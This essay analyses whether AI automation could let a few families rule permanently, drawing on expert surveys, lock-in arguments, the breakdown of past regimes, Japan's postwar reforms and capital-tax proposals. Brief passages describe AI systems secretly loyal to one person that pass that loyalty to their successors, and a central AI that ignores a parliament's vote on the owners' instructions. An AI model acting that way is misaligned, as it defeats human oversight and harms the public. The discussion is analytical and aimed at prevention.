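Fast automation would make several of the conditions for this scenario more likely at once. *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's summary of her own profile, lists three effects: human labour loses value, small groups gain large AI workforces, and one developer may pull far ahead of the rest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that if growth keeps accelerating, a small early lead becomes proportionally larger, even if everyone follows the same growth path.

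A common cause like this can make it much more likely that all five conditions hold. Suppose automation is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each condition has an 80% chance of holding if it is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. Each condition then has a 50% chance overall. If the conditions were independent, all five would hold about 3% of the time. Because they all depend on the speed of automation, all five hold about 16% of the time.

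Some conditions also work against each other. An AI system that obeys whoever owns it helps the owners run the economy, but also makes their companies easier for a government to confiscate. The more visibly a few families pull ahead, the more reason voters have to stop them while they still can.

A more careful method is to estimate how likely each condition is if the earlier ones hold. Someone might give politics a 30% chance of failing to undo a concentration of wealth today, but a 70% chance once machines do all the work and a few families own them. Even this method is easy to misuse. A person who divided the same story into ten steps instead of five, and still gave each step a 70% chance, would get 3% instead of 17%.

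The scenario can't be more likely than its least likely condition, however the conditions are related. The least likely is probably that ownership narrows to a few families, since unequal saving and returns could easily leave a hundred thousand rich households instead. Someone who gives that condition a 10% chance can't consistently give the scenario more than 10%, even if they are certain that machines will replace workers.

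### Some small group, or a few families

Rule by a few wealthy families is less likely than rule by some small group, because the group could instead consist of generals, party officials or company executives. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI lets some small group take over. If the group consists of wealthy families in a quarter of those cases, the chance of rule by families is 5%. If half of the cases with families also involve a central AI system, the chance of the full scenario is 2.5%.

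Details tend to make a story more convincing even as they make it less likely. Hadshar's story about Apex AI is easier to believe than a bare warning about concentrated power, partly because she says how many seats the company has on the council. But the exact sequence she describes will almost certainly not happen.

A narrow estimate can also be falsely reassuring. A reader commenting on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that defining a risk narrowly moves some of the danger into another category, and suggested giving the broader estimate as well. That is good advice here, because people who had lost all influence over their government might not care much whether a wealthy family or a general now controlled it.

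### What 272 experts thought

The survey closest to this subject is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. It asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three.

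One of the risks was power centralisation, which the study defined as "AI-driven concentration of power and resources within certain entities or groups", leading to an unfair distribution of benefits and more inequality. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, and 80 claimed expertise in this one. Each divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030.

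On average, the experts gave power centralisation an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and organisations took no new measures against AI risks. The 95% confidence interval, 12.1% to 24.8%, shows how much the average might vary between samples of similar experts, not how accurate their estimates are. The average fell to 11% when the experts assumed that governments and organisations would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

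Power centralisation ranked fourth of the 24 risks by average severity, with 3.47 out of 5. The top three all scored 3.49, so the order of these four means little. When Saeri and colleagues let every expert choose up to three main concerns from the full list, 23.5% chose power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks with 26.8%.

The 18% isn't an estimate for this scenario, because the study counted very different harms as catastrophic, including more than a million deaths, the worldwide collapse of democracy and a loss of more than $100 billion. A monopoly that overcharged its customers could therefore cause harm that counted as catastrophic, even if every government stayed in place. An authoritarian takeover of a single country would count only as severe, one level lower. One expert who expected severe harm was thinking of large companies driving AI start-ups out of business.

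The experts were also specialists in AI risk rather than proven forecasters. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. The experts disagreed most about catastrophic harm, and power centralisation was one of the risks with no historical frequency on which to base an estimate. The study is good evidence that people who work on AI risks take concentrated power seriously, but we can learn little from it about how likely a few families are to rule.

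### Other surveys and forecasts

A forecast about authoritarian government addresses the condition on politics more directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked AI experts how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. Two are now, China and Russia, and the median expert expected little change. But assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies would become authoritarian, and a 5% chance that at least three would.

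Rapid progress here means AI that matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks, so the question assumes much of what the scenario requires. Even then, the experts thought it more likely than not that at least seven of the eight would stay out of the authoritarian group. However, the forecast also counts dictatorships without rich owners, and it might miss a country that still held elections but where twenty families decided everything.

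Economists expect much less disruption than the scenario requires. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed 69 leading economists, along with AI experts, forecasters with strong records and members of the public. The economists gave a 14% chance of very rapid progress by 2030, meaning AI that could run a business like a competent chief executive and robots that could do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people.

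In that case, the median economist expected 55% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62.6% in 2025. AI would cause only about half of the fall. The richest tenth of households would own 80% of the country's wealth, compared with about 71% in Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. The United States last had a share that high in 1939, when it was very unequal but far from being ruled by twenty families.

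It's hard to see why more than half of adults would still want or expect a job if robots did nearly all industrial work faster than people could. Some of the economists gave good reasons to expect delay, such as that power plants and data centres take years to build and that electricity took decades to raise productivity after companies adopted it. But the economists may have relied too much on familiar trends. Their forecasts are evidence against full automation by 2050, but are little evidence about whether it would come later.

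Growth forecasts also fit poorly with rapidly widening wealth gaps. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median AI expert expected rich economies to grow 5% a year in 2050 after rapid AI progress, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. Trammell and Patel's argument depends on investment returns many times higher than today's, which would be hard to reconcile with 5% growth if the owners reinvested most of their earnings.

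Foreign policy experts disagree about whether AI will be centralised. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report that the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed 350 experts about the world in 2035. Of these, 46% expected that only a few actors would be able to develop the most advanced AI, while 54% expected that dozens of states and other groups would. These figures are shares of experts, so they don't imply a 46% chance of centralisation.

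The same experts agreed more about who would benefit. Brandt and Segal report that 68% expected the productivity gains to go mainly to rich economies or a few private actors, and 75% expected organisations outside government to gain leverage over states. Only 5% thought domestic regulators and courts would keep up with AI. These answers support the worry that politics would fail to undo a concentration of power, but "a few private actors" could be companies with millions of shareholders rather than a few wealthy families.

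People who work on AI safety have become more interested in takeovers by humans. In February 2026, the *Survey of AI safety leaders* questioned 59 people attending a summit on existential risk, and 73% wanted more work on AI-enabled human takeover. The survey didn't ask how likely such a takeover was. The median estimate for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, but that question didn't distinguish rule by a few people from rule by machines. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views and had given them essays recommending work on human takeover.

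*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the results of such surveys depend heavily on who takes part and how the questions are worded. The median respondent at the summit gave even odds of reaching AGI by 2033. The summit defined AGI as AI and machines that could do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The much larger 2023 survey of AI researchers put the even-odds date for the full automation of labour about eighty years later. Estimates of when the first condition might be met could therefore differ by decades depending on which group one trusts.

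### How the writers rate their own scenarios

Carvalho calls his scenario a tail risk, but it is harsher than the six conditions require, because nearly everyone dies. A world where the owners paid everyone a comfortable allowance would also meet the conditions. So someone could agree that Carvalho's ending is unlikely and still think rule by a few families is fairly likely.

80,000 Hours currently ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems. But Hadshar labels her profile of the problem exploratory, and advises most people to keep the risk in mind instead of working on it directly, because plans carried out badly could backfire. A problem can deserve this priority without being likely, if it would do enormous harm and few people are working on it. The ranking covers rule by dictators and company executives as well as by families.

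Trammell and Patel are more confident, but they make a narrower claim, that inequality will probably keep growing after full automation. This concerns who owns the wealth, not who rules. Borretti and Alexander discuss rule by oligarchs more directly, and both doubt that it would happen.

### What AI has changed so far

The economist Paul Krugman thinks AI will make the United States more oligarchic, probably without putting millions of people out of work. He argues that spending on AI is crowding out other investment, especially in housing and manufacturing. Data centres use vast amounts of capital but employ few people. If a company builds one instead of a factory, demand for workers is lower, so wages grow more slowly and might even fall after inflation.

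He distinguishes between small and large owners of capital. A retired teacher with a small pension fund and a billionaire both receive income from capital, but most of that income goes to the very wealthy. A falling labour share therefore makes a small group richer, and they can use the money to gain political influence.

This argument is about building AI more than about machines replacing workers. If the construction boom ended, investment could return to housing and factories, and the demand for workers could recover. In that case, the argument would provide little evidence about whether the economy could run without labour. It is more relevant to ownership and politics, because wealth and influence gained during a temporary boom could last after the boom ends.

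Much of the shift in income from work to wealth also happened before AI could have caused it. Krugman says the American economy has increasingly rewarded wealth over work for 25 years, and that the labour share was already falling rapidly before the AI boom. Most of those 25 years came before ChatGPT's release in 2022. The fall so far is modest compared with what full automation could bring, which is a labour share close to zero.

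In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, Krugman (2026) attributes the concentration of American wealth and power to a political turn in the 1980s, followed by low taxes on capital and weak antitrust enforcement. He thinks AI would have done much less damage in the 1950s or 1960s, when taxes were strongly progressive and regulation was robust. If he is right, AI is speeding up a process that governments helped to start and could slow. He acknowledges that AI's effects might provoke a political reaction against the oligarchy.

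Employment among younger workers is a more direct sign of AI's effects. The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap* (2026) reports that it has started to decline in fields exposed to AI. Companies may be using AI for tasks they used to give to new graduates. But a general hiring slowdown would also hurt first-time job seekers more than people who already have jobs, so the decline alone doesn't prove that AI is the cause.

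*AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a preprint that had not been peer-reviewed when it appeared, finds that models differ widely in their forecasts of which jobs are vulnerable to AI. It argues more confidently that AI's computing needs have concentrated capital further and given technology companies a stronger interest in capturing their regulators.

AI's clearest effect so far has therefore been on where companies invest. It may have reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, but the falling labour share and the growth of large fortunes have older causes. This evidence does not yet show that the economy could run without workers. Hadshar also notes that income inequality between people worldwide is falling and that no country accounts for more than a quarter of the world's GDP.

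### Observations that should change the estimate

Evidence about the speed of automation should change the estimate most, because that speed affects several conditions at once. In the example with fast and slow automation, learning that automation would be fast would raise the scenario's probability from 16% to 33%, and learning that it would be slow would reduce the probability to almost nothing. If all five conditions were independent with 50% chances, raising one of them to 60% would only increase the joint probability from 3.1% to 3.8%.

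Each of these observations bears mainly on one condition:

| Condition | What should raise the estimate | What should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is no longer needed | Capital's share of income in rich countries rises well above 40% and stays there after the AI construction boom | Robots do most factory work, but the labour share holds steady |
| Ownership concentrates in a few families | A few families keep gaining on the rest of the richest 0.1% | Most of AI's profits go to thousands of firms that use it, with many shareholders |
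| AI is centralised | The best developer's lead grows from months to years | Rivals keep catching up within months, even after AI does most AI research |
| Politics does not undo the concentration | Legislatures repeatedly drop popular taxes or rules that AI companies oppose | A government passes a large tax on AI profits despite the companies' objections, and collects it |
| The owners keep control | Families gain personal control of AI that armies or police depend on | A government takes over a leading AI company and its owners can't prevent it |

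The gap between the richest families and the merely very rich would tell us more about the second condition than the total wealth of the richest 0.1%. The evidence on the third condition is so far mostly against centralisation, because the company with the best AI models has changed often, though a few companies own most of the chips.

Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that the 568 political scientists it surveyed in July thought American democracy had partly recovered from its low points during Donald Trump's second term, though they still had serious concerns. This is mildly encouraging, because a democracy that can recover has a better chance of taxing or breaking up large fortunes. But the respondents were rating democracy in an economy that still needs workers, so the survey can't show how well the same institutions would hold up if the economy no longer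 needed workers.

Evidence against rule by families may not be good news. If a president seized the leading AI companies and answered to nobody, we should lower our estimate for this scenario but raise our estimate for rule by some small group.

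## What would make the arrangement last, and what could end it

The scenario's sixth condition is that the arrangement lasts. No ruling class has held power permanently. AI could weaken most of the forces that ended earlier regimes, but foreign rivals would remain a threat as long as there was more than one great power.

### Three senses of "reversible"

An arrangement is legally reversible if some rule allows people to change it. It is practically reversible if someone outside the ruling group has the means to change it, and motivationally reversible if someone with the means wants the change enough to act.

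Suppose a town's charter lets residents cancel the water company's contract with a year's notice. When the town adopted the charter, it employed its own engineers and owned a second reservoir. Since then, the engineers have retired and the town has sold the reservoir to the company. The charter hasn't changed and any court would uphold the right to cancel, so the arrangement is still legally reversible. It is no longer reversible in practice, because cancelling would leave the residents without water.

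Suppose a country's parliament votes to nationalise the families' power stations, as the constitution allows. The central AI system keeps the share register and runs the power stations, and it is instructed to obey the families, so it ignores the vote. The police can't enforce the new law because their robots run on the same system.

Lock-in can be motivational, meaning that rulers could change society but never will. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how present events could shape the very long run, points out that defining lock-in as a state nobody can escape leaves out this case. The rulers' subjects might not want change either. If rulers could choose the preferences of AI systems, and eventually of children, they could create a population that sincerely supported them and needed no policing.

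A milder version requires no new technology. People who have lived comfortably all their lives may see no reason to risk their income for a vote, so they may never try to cancel the contract or find out whether they still can.

### What has ended concentrated rule before

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) covers the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. About half of all regime changes replaced one autocracy with another. The families could therefore lose power without the rest of the population gaining a say.

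AI would probably make succession disputes less common. Better medicine could keep founders alive for much longer, and trusts could hold their fortunes together after they died. Forethought imagines a more extreme case in which Stalin trains an AI to imitate his personality, then fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. The copies might still fight each other for power, since each might share Stalin's desire to be in charge.

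**Defection by soldiers and officials.** Coups accounted for as much as half of all removals of autocrats in the 1960s and 1970s but less than 10% in the last years of data, which ended in 2012, according to SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street*. Lawfare's *The Foreign Policy Essay* attributes the decline partly to there being fewer military regimes, which usually replaced leaders by coup, and partly to Western countries cutting off aid after coups, neither of which implies that soldiers have become more loyal.

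With a fully automated army, rulers would no longer face the danger that soldiers refuse an order. Only people who could change the army's software could still stage a coup. Hadshar describes how a company or country with much better hackers could take over or disable many military AI systems at once.

**Revolt.** SBS reports that the share of removals due to revolts rose from 4% to 12% after the Cold War, and reached a quarter between 2010 and 2012, the years of the Arab Spring. *Going, going, gone?*, by Gleditsch, Olar and Radean, argues that protests threaten leaders because people stop cooperating, which makes the country harder to govern, and because members of the ruling coalition become more likely to change sides. But full automation would weaken both effects, since the owners would need little cooperation and have few human allies who could desert them.

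**Lost wars and foreign rivals** could still end the regime as long as another great power had capable AI of its own. Even without a war, a rival could shelter exiles, supply rebels with weapons or show people that another way of life was possible. Forethought describes two ways this could change. Defence might become so much easier than attack that no country could conquer another. Or two governments could sign a treaty and build their military AI to enforce it, which might make both regimes safer from each other and harder for anyone else to remove.

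Foreign threats would disappear if one country or alliance dominated the world. Forethought expects one to become far more powerful than the rest if AI progress is explosive, though this is a judgement.

**Economic failure.** An economic failure would be less dangerous to these families than it was to past rulers. In 1789 the French king was close to bankruptcy and summoned an assembly, the Estates-General, to get support for new taxes, but it soon turned against him. Families who owned nearly everything wouldn't need to ask anyone for money, and robot soldiers wouldn't desert over unpaid wages. A bad enough failure would still endanger the families if it left them weaker than a foreign rival or cut the power to their robots.

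### The argument that institutions could last for millions of years

The strongest case for permanence comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals and to build institutions that pursue those goals for millions of years or longer. Applied to this scenario, the argument has four premises:

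1. Developers can build an AI system that understands a set of rules and reliably wants to enforce them.
2. The system controls enough force to stop anyone who wants to override it.
3. It can keep its goals unchanged as it learns and as its hardware wears out.
4. No disaster or outside power destroys it.

In Forethought's summary of how this might work, a dominant power writes a constitution, trains an AI system to enforce it and makes every military and police robot obey that system. The power stores copies of the AI in several places and, as later versions learn and change, reloads the original to check that they still have the same aims. This would be like asking the framers of the American constitution what they meant instead of leaving the Supreme Court to work it out.

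The third premise is the easiest to defend, because computers can correct copying errors. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of developing a fault each year, and the system compares its copies annually and repairs any that differ from the majority. A single copy would have a 63% chance of developing a fault within 1,000 years. With seven copies that fail independently, a majority would fail in the same year only about once in 29 billion years.

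Keeping seven copies of the instructions protects them from random damage but not from mistakes in the original. If the founders worded a rule badly, all seven copies would have the same bad wording. The copies might also fail together, since a hacker who found a weakness in one could use it against the others.

The rulers wouldn't need all this technology at the start. Forethought uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" to describe how a short period of secure rule could grow into a very long one. Rulers who are safe for 10 years use the time to make themselves safe for another 20, then for another 40, and so on.

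For this to continue forever, each period also has to be safer than the last. Suppose the rulers have a 10% chance of losing power in each period. After seven periods, or 1,270 years, they have a 48% chance of still being in charge, and that chance keeps falling towards zero. If the risk instead halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power. Even the first case would satisfy the sixth condition, which requires only that the regime last more than a few decades.

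### Objections to the lock-in argument

The first premise depends on developers being able to make AI reliably loyal, and nobody yet knows how to prove that they can. The second and fourth are hard to satisfy while rival powers exist, unless defence is much easier than attack.

In *Will World Government Rot?*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson asks whether a world government would decay with age, though he doesn't claim to know. Large software systems tend to get worse as they age, because each addition makes formerly separate parts depend on one another, until engineers give up and start again. Law codes also grow more tangled, older firms grow more slowly, and industries with very few firms innovate less. Hanson also cites research by Marten Scheffer and colleagues showing that premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged.

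A central AI system could rewrite its own software from scratch, but each rewrite might change its goals. Checking with the original version would reduce this risk only if the original could still understand the world. After a thousand years, for example, a rule about who may own a company might be impossible to apply because nothing like a company exists anymore.

Decay also might not end the regime. A decaying empire usually falls to a neighbour or a rebel army, but a worldwide regime with loyal robots could become poorer and less competent and still stay in power. Hanson's argument therefore gives more reason to expect life to get worse than to expect the families to fall.

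The lock-in argument supports the survival of a fixed set of rules more strongly than the survival of rule by a family. An AI system that enforced the founders' constitution against everyone would also enforce it against the founders' grandchildren, who would live under it like everyone else unless they could amend it. If they could, the arrangement would last only as long as they agreed with one another.

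### What has reduced inequality in the past

The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that large falls in inequality have come almost entirely from mass warfare, revolution, state collapse and epidemics. He says inequality has otherwise tended to grow ever since farming created landed property (*Take your pick*, London Review of Books). He concludes that, with very rare exceptions, greater equality "was only ever brought forth in sorrow" (quoted in RANE's *The Price We Pay for Better Living*, 2017).

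RANE also explains why poor societies can't be extremely unequal. An elite can take only what is left after everyone else has enough to survive. Suppose people need $1,000 a year to live and the average income is $2,000. If a tiny elite took all the rest, the Gini coefficient would be 0.5. With an average income of $100,000, it could reach 0.99. Full automation would raise the limit on inequality by raising average income, and most past societies seem to have moved towards their limit.

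Scheidel's evidence is even less encouraging for this scenario because some of the causes he identifies reduced inequality through their effects on labour. The Black Death raised wages in much of Europe by making workers scarce. If people could no longer sell their labour, an epidemic would leave the survivors no better off. Mass warfare led governments to tax the rich when they needed millions of soldiers, and robot armies would remove that need. State collapse could still wipe out fortunes that depended on courts and police, unless the families' own robots protected their property.

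In *Origine et fondements de l'égalité*, Kesztenbaum (2019) objects that the book deals only with economic inequality and relies on one or two simplistic measures. This matters here because people can gain political power without becoming much richer, or become richer without gaining power. Fourteenth-century labourers, for example, earned more after the plague but had no say in who governed them. In *Book Review*, Iacono (2018) considers the book a key contribution but hopes it will prompt more research on peaceful routes to equality.

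### Japan after 1945

Before 1945, a few families owned the zaibatsu, groups of companies that dominated Japan's economy, and many farmers rented the land they worked. Within a few years of Japan's defeat, the families had lost control of their companies and most former tenants owned their farms.

| What the state took | Amount | Who took it |
|---|---|---|
| Farmland | About 1.93 million cho (4.7 million acres), over a third of the total | The Japanese government, under the occupation's direction |
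| Shares owned by holding companies | 150 million shares, worth over ¥6.8 billion | A Japanese commission acting on occupation orders |
| Taxable wealth of the ten largest zaibatsu family groups | About ¥630 million, or 85% | Japan's Ministry of Finance |
| Securities that 56 family members still held after that tax | ¥546 million | The same commission |

The figures for land and holding companies come from Takeda (2004), in *Contemporary Economic History of Japan*, and those for the families from Ericson, in *The Wealth of Zaibatsu Owner Families*.

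The Allied occupation, under the American general Douglas MacArthur, had the power to impose all this. In October 1946, officials loaded 46 boxes of stock and bond certificates from the Mitsui and Mitsubishi head offices onto two trucks and drove them away under armed guard. Japan was in no position to resist. *Fiscal and Monetary Policies in the Environment of Postwar Inflation*, from Japan's Ministry of Finance, cites estimates that the war had cost the country a quarter of its assets and 80% of its ships.

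Japan's land reform shows the difference that outside power made. According to Takeda, a first plan from the agriculture ministry would have let resident landlords keep up to 5 cho, or about 12 acres. Critics called it a half measure, and a second reform under the occupation's leadership cut the limit for rented land to 1 cho. The share of farmland worked by tenants fell from 45.9% to 9.9%. The University of Pittsburgh's *Allied Occupation of Japan, 1945-52* reports that inflation then cut the burden of the land buyers' mortgages by over 80% in three years.

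*Agricultural land reform in postwar Japan* (Kawagoe, 1999) finds that transferring land from landlords to tenants had little effect on output and no apparent effect on the size of farms. The tenants were already doing the work, so farming could continue without the landlords. An automated economy could also continue without its former owners, but only if the machines obeyed the new ones.

The zaibatsu families stayed much richer than other people. Ericson found that the commission persuaded the occupation to compensate the families in cash instead of restricted bonds. Their net assets fell by 17% in nominal terms between 1945 and 1950, but they fell by 97% after inflation. The tax reduced their taxable wealth from 308 times to 47 times that of people too poor to pay it.

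The families lost their control over business more completely. The government made the 56 family members give up their company posts, then removed 309 relatives and almost 2,800 executives with ties to the families. Some descendants later became senior managers, and one former owner bought back a hotel company from its employees, but the families never regained their old position.

The occupation authorities became less willing to break up companies while they still had the power to do so. They named 325 companies for possible break-up but divided only 11 after the United States eased its policy. The three successors of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries merged again in 1964. The proportion of shares held by individuals and other small holders rose from 53.1% in 1945 to 69.1% in 1949, then fell to 53.8% in 1953, partly because people had too few savings to keep buying shares.

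In the scenario, the families might still control the factories even if a conqueror seized every share certificate. Japan's reforms also depended on a foreign army that its wealthy families didn't control, and there would be no such army if one group ruled the world.

### Changes without a war or revolution

Taiwan is one of the best examples of large-scale redistribution without a war or revolution of its own. Taiwan Today describes four stages: the government leased public land to tenants, limited rents on private land to 37.5% of the crop, sold public land to farmers, and transferred landlords' land to the people who farmed it. But to Taiwan's landlords, the government was almost as much an outside force as MacArthur was in Japan. It had recently arrived from mainland China with its own army, owed the landlords little, and had just lost a civil war to communists who promised land to peasants.

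Between 1870 and 1909, the British parliament passed laws that helped Irish tenants buy their farms, and the 1903 law paid landlords a bonus for selling. Most landlords gave up their land without losing a war. Tenants had given them more reason to sell by organising rent strikes and boycotts. Those tactics worked because the landlords lived on the rent, whereas the owners in this scenario wouldn't need anything from their tenants.

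South Africa's white minority commanded the army and owned most of the economy, yet it negotiated an end to its rule and held an election open to all adults in 1994. The government faced foreign sanctions and strikes by black workers, whom the country's mines and factories depended on. Thousands of people died in political violence during the talks, but the country avoided a civil war. Twenty years later, it still had one of the world's most unequal income distributions, which shows that minority rule can end while extreme inequality continues.

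These cases are too few and too different to prove a rule, but in each one, either someone outside the owning class already commanded an army or ordinary people could withhold something the owners needed. Full automation would remove most of what ordinary people could withhold, so it would matter much more whether someone outside the owning class commanded an army.

### What decides whether people could still end it

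If an elected government, rather than the families, controlled the army, it could still take back companies, records and power stations. People would have to secure that control before robots could overpower the remaining human soldiers, and that point might come long before the whole army was automated. Hadshar notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a successful coup, because the rest of the army stood aside.

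Hadshar describes AI systems that appear to work normally but are secretly loyal to one person. If such a system helped to build its successors, it could pass that loyalty on, and the loyalty might be undetectable by the time an army bought the latest version. Inspectors would therefore have to check the AI systems used in development, well before the military used the systems they helped to build.

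Rival centres of production would make the arrangement easier to end, because outsiders could still get food, electricity and machines if the owners cut them off. A rival data centre wouldn't count if it bought its electricity from the owners, and neither would a robot factory that needed their chips. A region or country would need its own mines, chip factories and power stations before the central AI system controlled the rest, because the owners could then stop anyone from building new ones.

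A foreign rival could serve the same purpose, but only if it was willing to help. The rulers of two great powers might find it safer to support each other than to arm each other's critics.

How long the arrangement lasts depends partly on whether outsiders can amend ownership records and AI instructions. People have to settle this when they write the instructions, because an AI system told to prevent changes would treat a later attempt to change them as an attack. If amendments needed the approval of parliament, a court and the families, the families could block any change. If any one of the three could make changes alone, whoever took control of the court could rewrite everything. Requiring any two to agree would let parliament and the court overrule the families, provided both were still independent of them.

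Making instructions easy to amend is also risky, because a would-be dictator could amend them. The safest arrangement would probably make changes slow and public without letting the owners veto them.

How long the arrangement lasts may depend partly on whether people can find out what is happening and organise. Hadshar worries that people could lose this ability, but she also describes ways AI could strengthen it. Competition could give ordinary people AI advisers nearly as good as those of the powerful, and AI could make government more transparent or help large groups work out what they want.

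People would have to protect this ability first, because without it they would not notice the other three disappearing. A parliament could inspect military AI every year and still learn nothing if the owners' system wrote the inspection reports. Independent experts and records would have to be in place before officials came to rely on that system, while someone could still check its reports against what was happening.

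## Measures that would prevent the scenario or keep it reversible

Most of the proposed measures target either the second condition, by spreading ownership, or the fourth, by keeping governments able to overrule the owners. Few target the first. A government could encourage technology that makes workers more useful, but Trammell and Patel think trying to keep labour essential forever is hopeless. For labour to keep its share of a growing economy, wages would have to keep rising, which would increase the savings from replacing workers with machines. Slower automation could still give governments time to adopt other measures.

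### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel's main proposal, taken from Piketty, is a high tax on capital whose rate rises with the size of the fortune. In an earlier example, a family that reinvested 90% of a 25% return grew its fortune 10 percentage points a year faster than a family that reinvested half. A yearly 10% tax on the larger fortune would cancel that advantage. A one-time 5% tax would barely matter, because the family would regain its relative position in little more than half a year.

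The economist Tom Holden pointed out to Trammell that a tax on consumption could also equalise what people have after tax. Trammell and Patel accept this but prefer to redistribute the capital itself, because owners who pay a heavy tax on their spending still control their factories. A family could also avoid a 60% tax on spending by reinvesting everything until a friendlier government cut the rate.

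The main objection to all these taxes is that they slow growth, and Trammell and Patel concede that this effect would be larger than it is today. After full automation, growth would come mainly from machines building more machines, so a lower saving rate would permanently reduce the growth rate. In the earlier example of two rival countries, the one that spent a fifth of its income had an economy less than a tenth the size of its rival's after 50 years, though it had still grown more than 40,000-fold. Someone with no other income would probably accept that trade-off, but a government with a hostile, faster-growing neighbour might not.

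In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel describe a tax that would avoid this cost in a simple model. The government would tax spending at a flat rate and divide the revenue equally among everyone. This wouldn't discourage saving, because the rate would be the same every year. But it wouldn't stop the fortunes that earn the highest returns from outgrowing the rest.

### Capital that leaves

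The owners' best defence against a capital tax would be to invest somewhere else. Suppose an investor has 100 machines in each of two countries, and one country raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing machines in place but reinvests all the returns from both countries in the one with the lower tax. When the total has grown from 200 machines to 300, the low-tax country has 200 and the other still has the original 100. This takes about 8 years if capital earns 5% a year, and about 7 months if it earns 100%.

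The investor doesn't have to ship any machines. The example also leaves out wear and obsolescence, which would speed up the process. If machines lose 30% of their value each year and nobody replaces them, those in the high-tax country are worth half as much in under two years.

Full automation would also remove a reason to keep factories in countries that tax them. A factory that needs skilled workers has to be near them, but robots could run one in an empty desert. Eventually they might run one at sea or in space, where no country collects taxes.

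Trammell and Patel therefore think countries would have to tax capital together. Their precedent is from 2010, when the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers. Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. But tax havens are easy to threaten today because their small populations keep their economies small. A haven full of robot factories could outgrow the countries trying to punish it, so an agreement would be much easier to enforce if governments made it before full automation.

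Countries could also tax companies where they sell their products instead of where they make them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) mentions a proposal to base companies' contributions to a public fund on their domestic sales. This could work well while most people still have money to spend, but it would raise nothing from a palace household, which has no sales.

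### Inheritance, land and machines

Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances especially heavily and add to small ones, perhaps with a grant for every newborn. They cite research suggesting that about half of what people leave behind is money they had meant to spend but didn't live long enough to. Taxing inheritances should therefore do less to discourage saving than taxing the living would.

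A 50% tax every 30 years would slow a fortune's growth as much as splitting it between two heirs does, enough to cancel a 2-point advantage but not a 10-point one. Owners could avoid the tax by putting their wealth in a trust that never ends, or by living for centuries. The law would therefore also have to tax trusts and very old fortunes at regular intervals.

Land and minerals can't move abroad, and taxing them doesn't reduce the supply. But a tax can't take more than the resource earns. If a field rents for $1,000 a year and the tax is $1,100, nobody will want to own it. Natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, or roughly $600 a year for each person alive. If the economy grew a hundredfold and the share stayed the same, the tax could pay everyone $60,000 a year while leaving the owners with the other 95% of income. The tax could prevent poverty without doing much about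 concentrated ownership.

Growiec and colleagues compare taxes on different parts of an AI economy. They expect software to become abundant while chips and robots stay scarce, so nearly all income would go to the owners of hardware. A tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, could raise useful revenue at first but would later become almost irrelevant. Their model leaves out how markets and savers would respond, so they can rank the taxes but not estimate how much each would raise.

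Larsen and colleagues propose capping the number of robots and the amount of computing power. Companies would buy permits at auction before building more, and the public would receive the proceeds as a dividend. This would be harder to evade than a tax on profits because companies would have to pay before building. But the cap would deliberately slow growth, and it would fail if one large country ignored it or if officials sold permits cheaply to their friends.

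Governments could also limit how quickly fortunes grow without calling it a tax. Trammell and Patel suggest requiring rich people to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American foundations already must. They admit that this amounts to a 100% tax on saving above a certain level, and that owners might disguise investments, such as research, as spending. To narrow the gap in returns, they suggest taxing private companies more heavily than public ones or letting banks invest small savers' deposits more freely, though the latter could leave taxpayers covering the banks' losses.

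### Who should hold the capital

A government that raises money for its citizens can pay them an income or give them some control over the capital itself. Trammell and Ho order the main schemes by how much control each gives citizens. The first two columns of the table follow their ordering, and the third gives an obvious weakness of each scheme.

| Scheme | What ordinary people control | How the owners could defeat it |
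|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing | Stop giving |
| Universal basic income | Their votes for the politicians who tax and regulate companies | Capture the government or move the companies abroad |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Shares that the state holds and votes for them | Influence whoever appoints the fund's managers |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares, with dividends and possibly votes | Buy the shares from people who need cash |
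| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Machines they can shut down themselves | Build new machines without switches |

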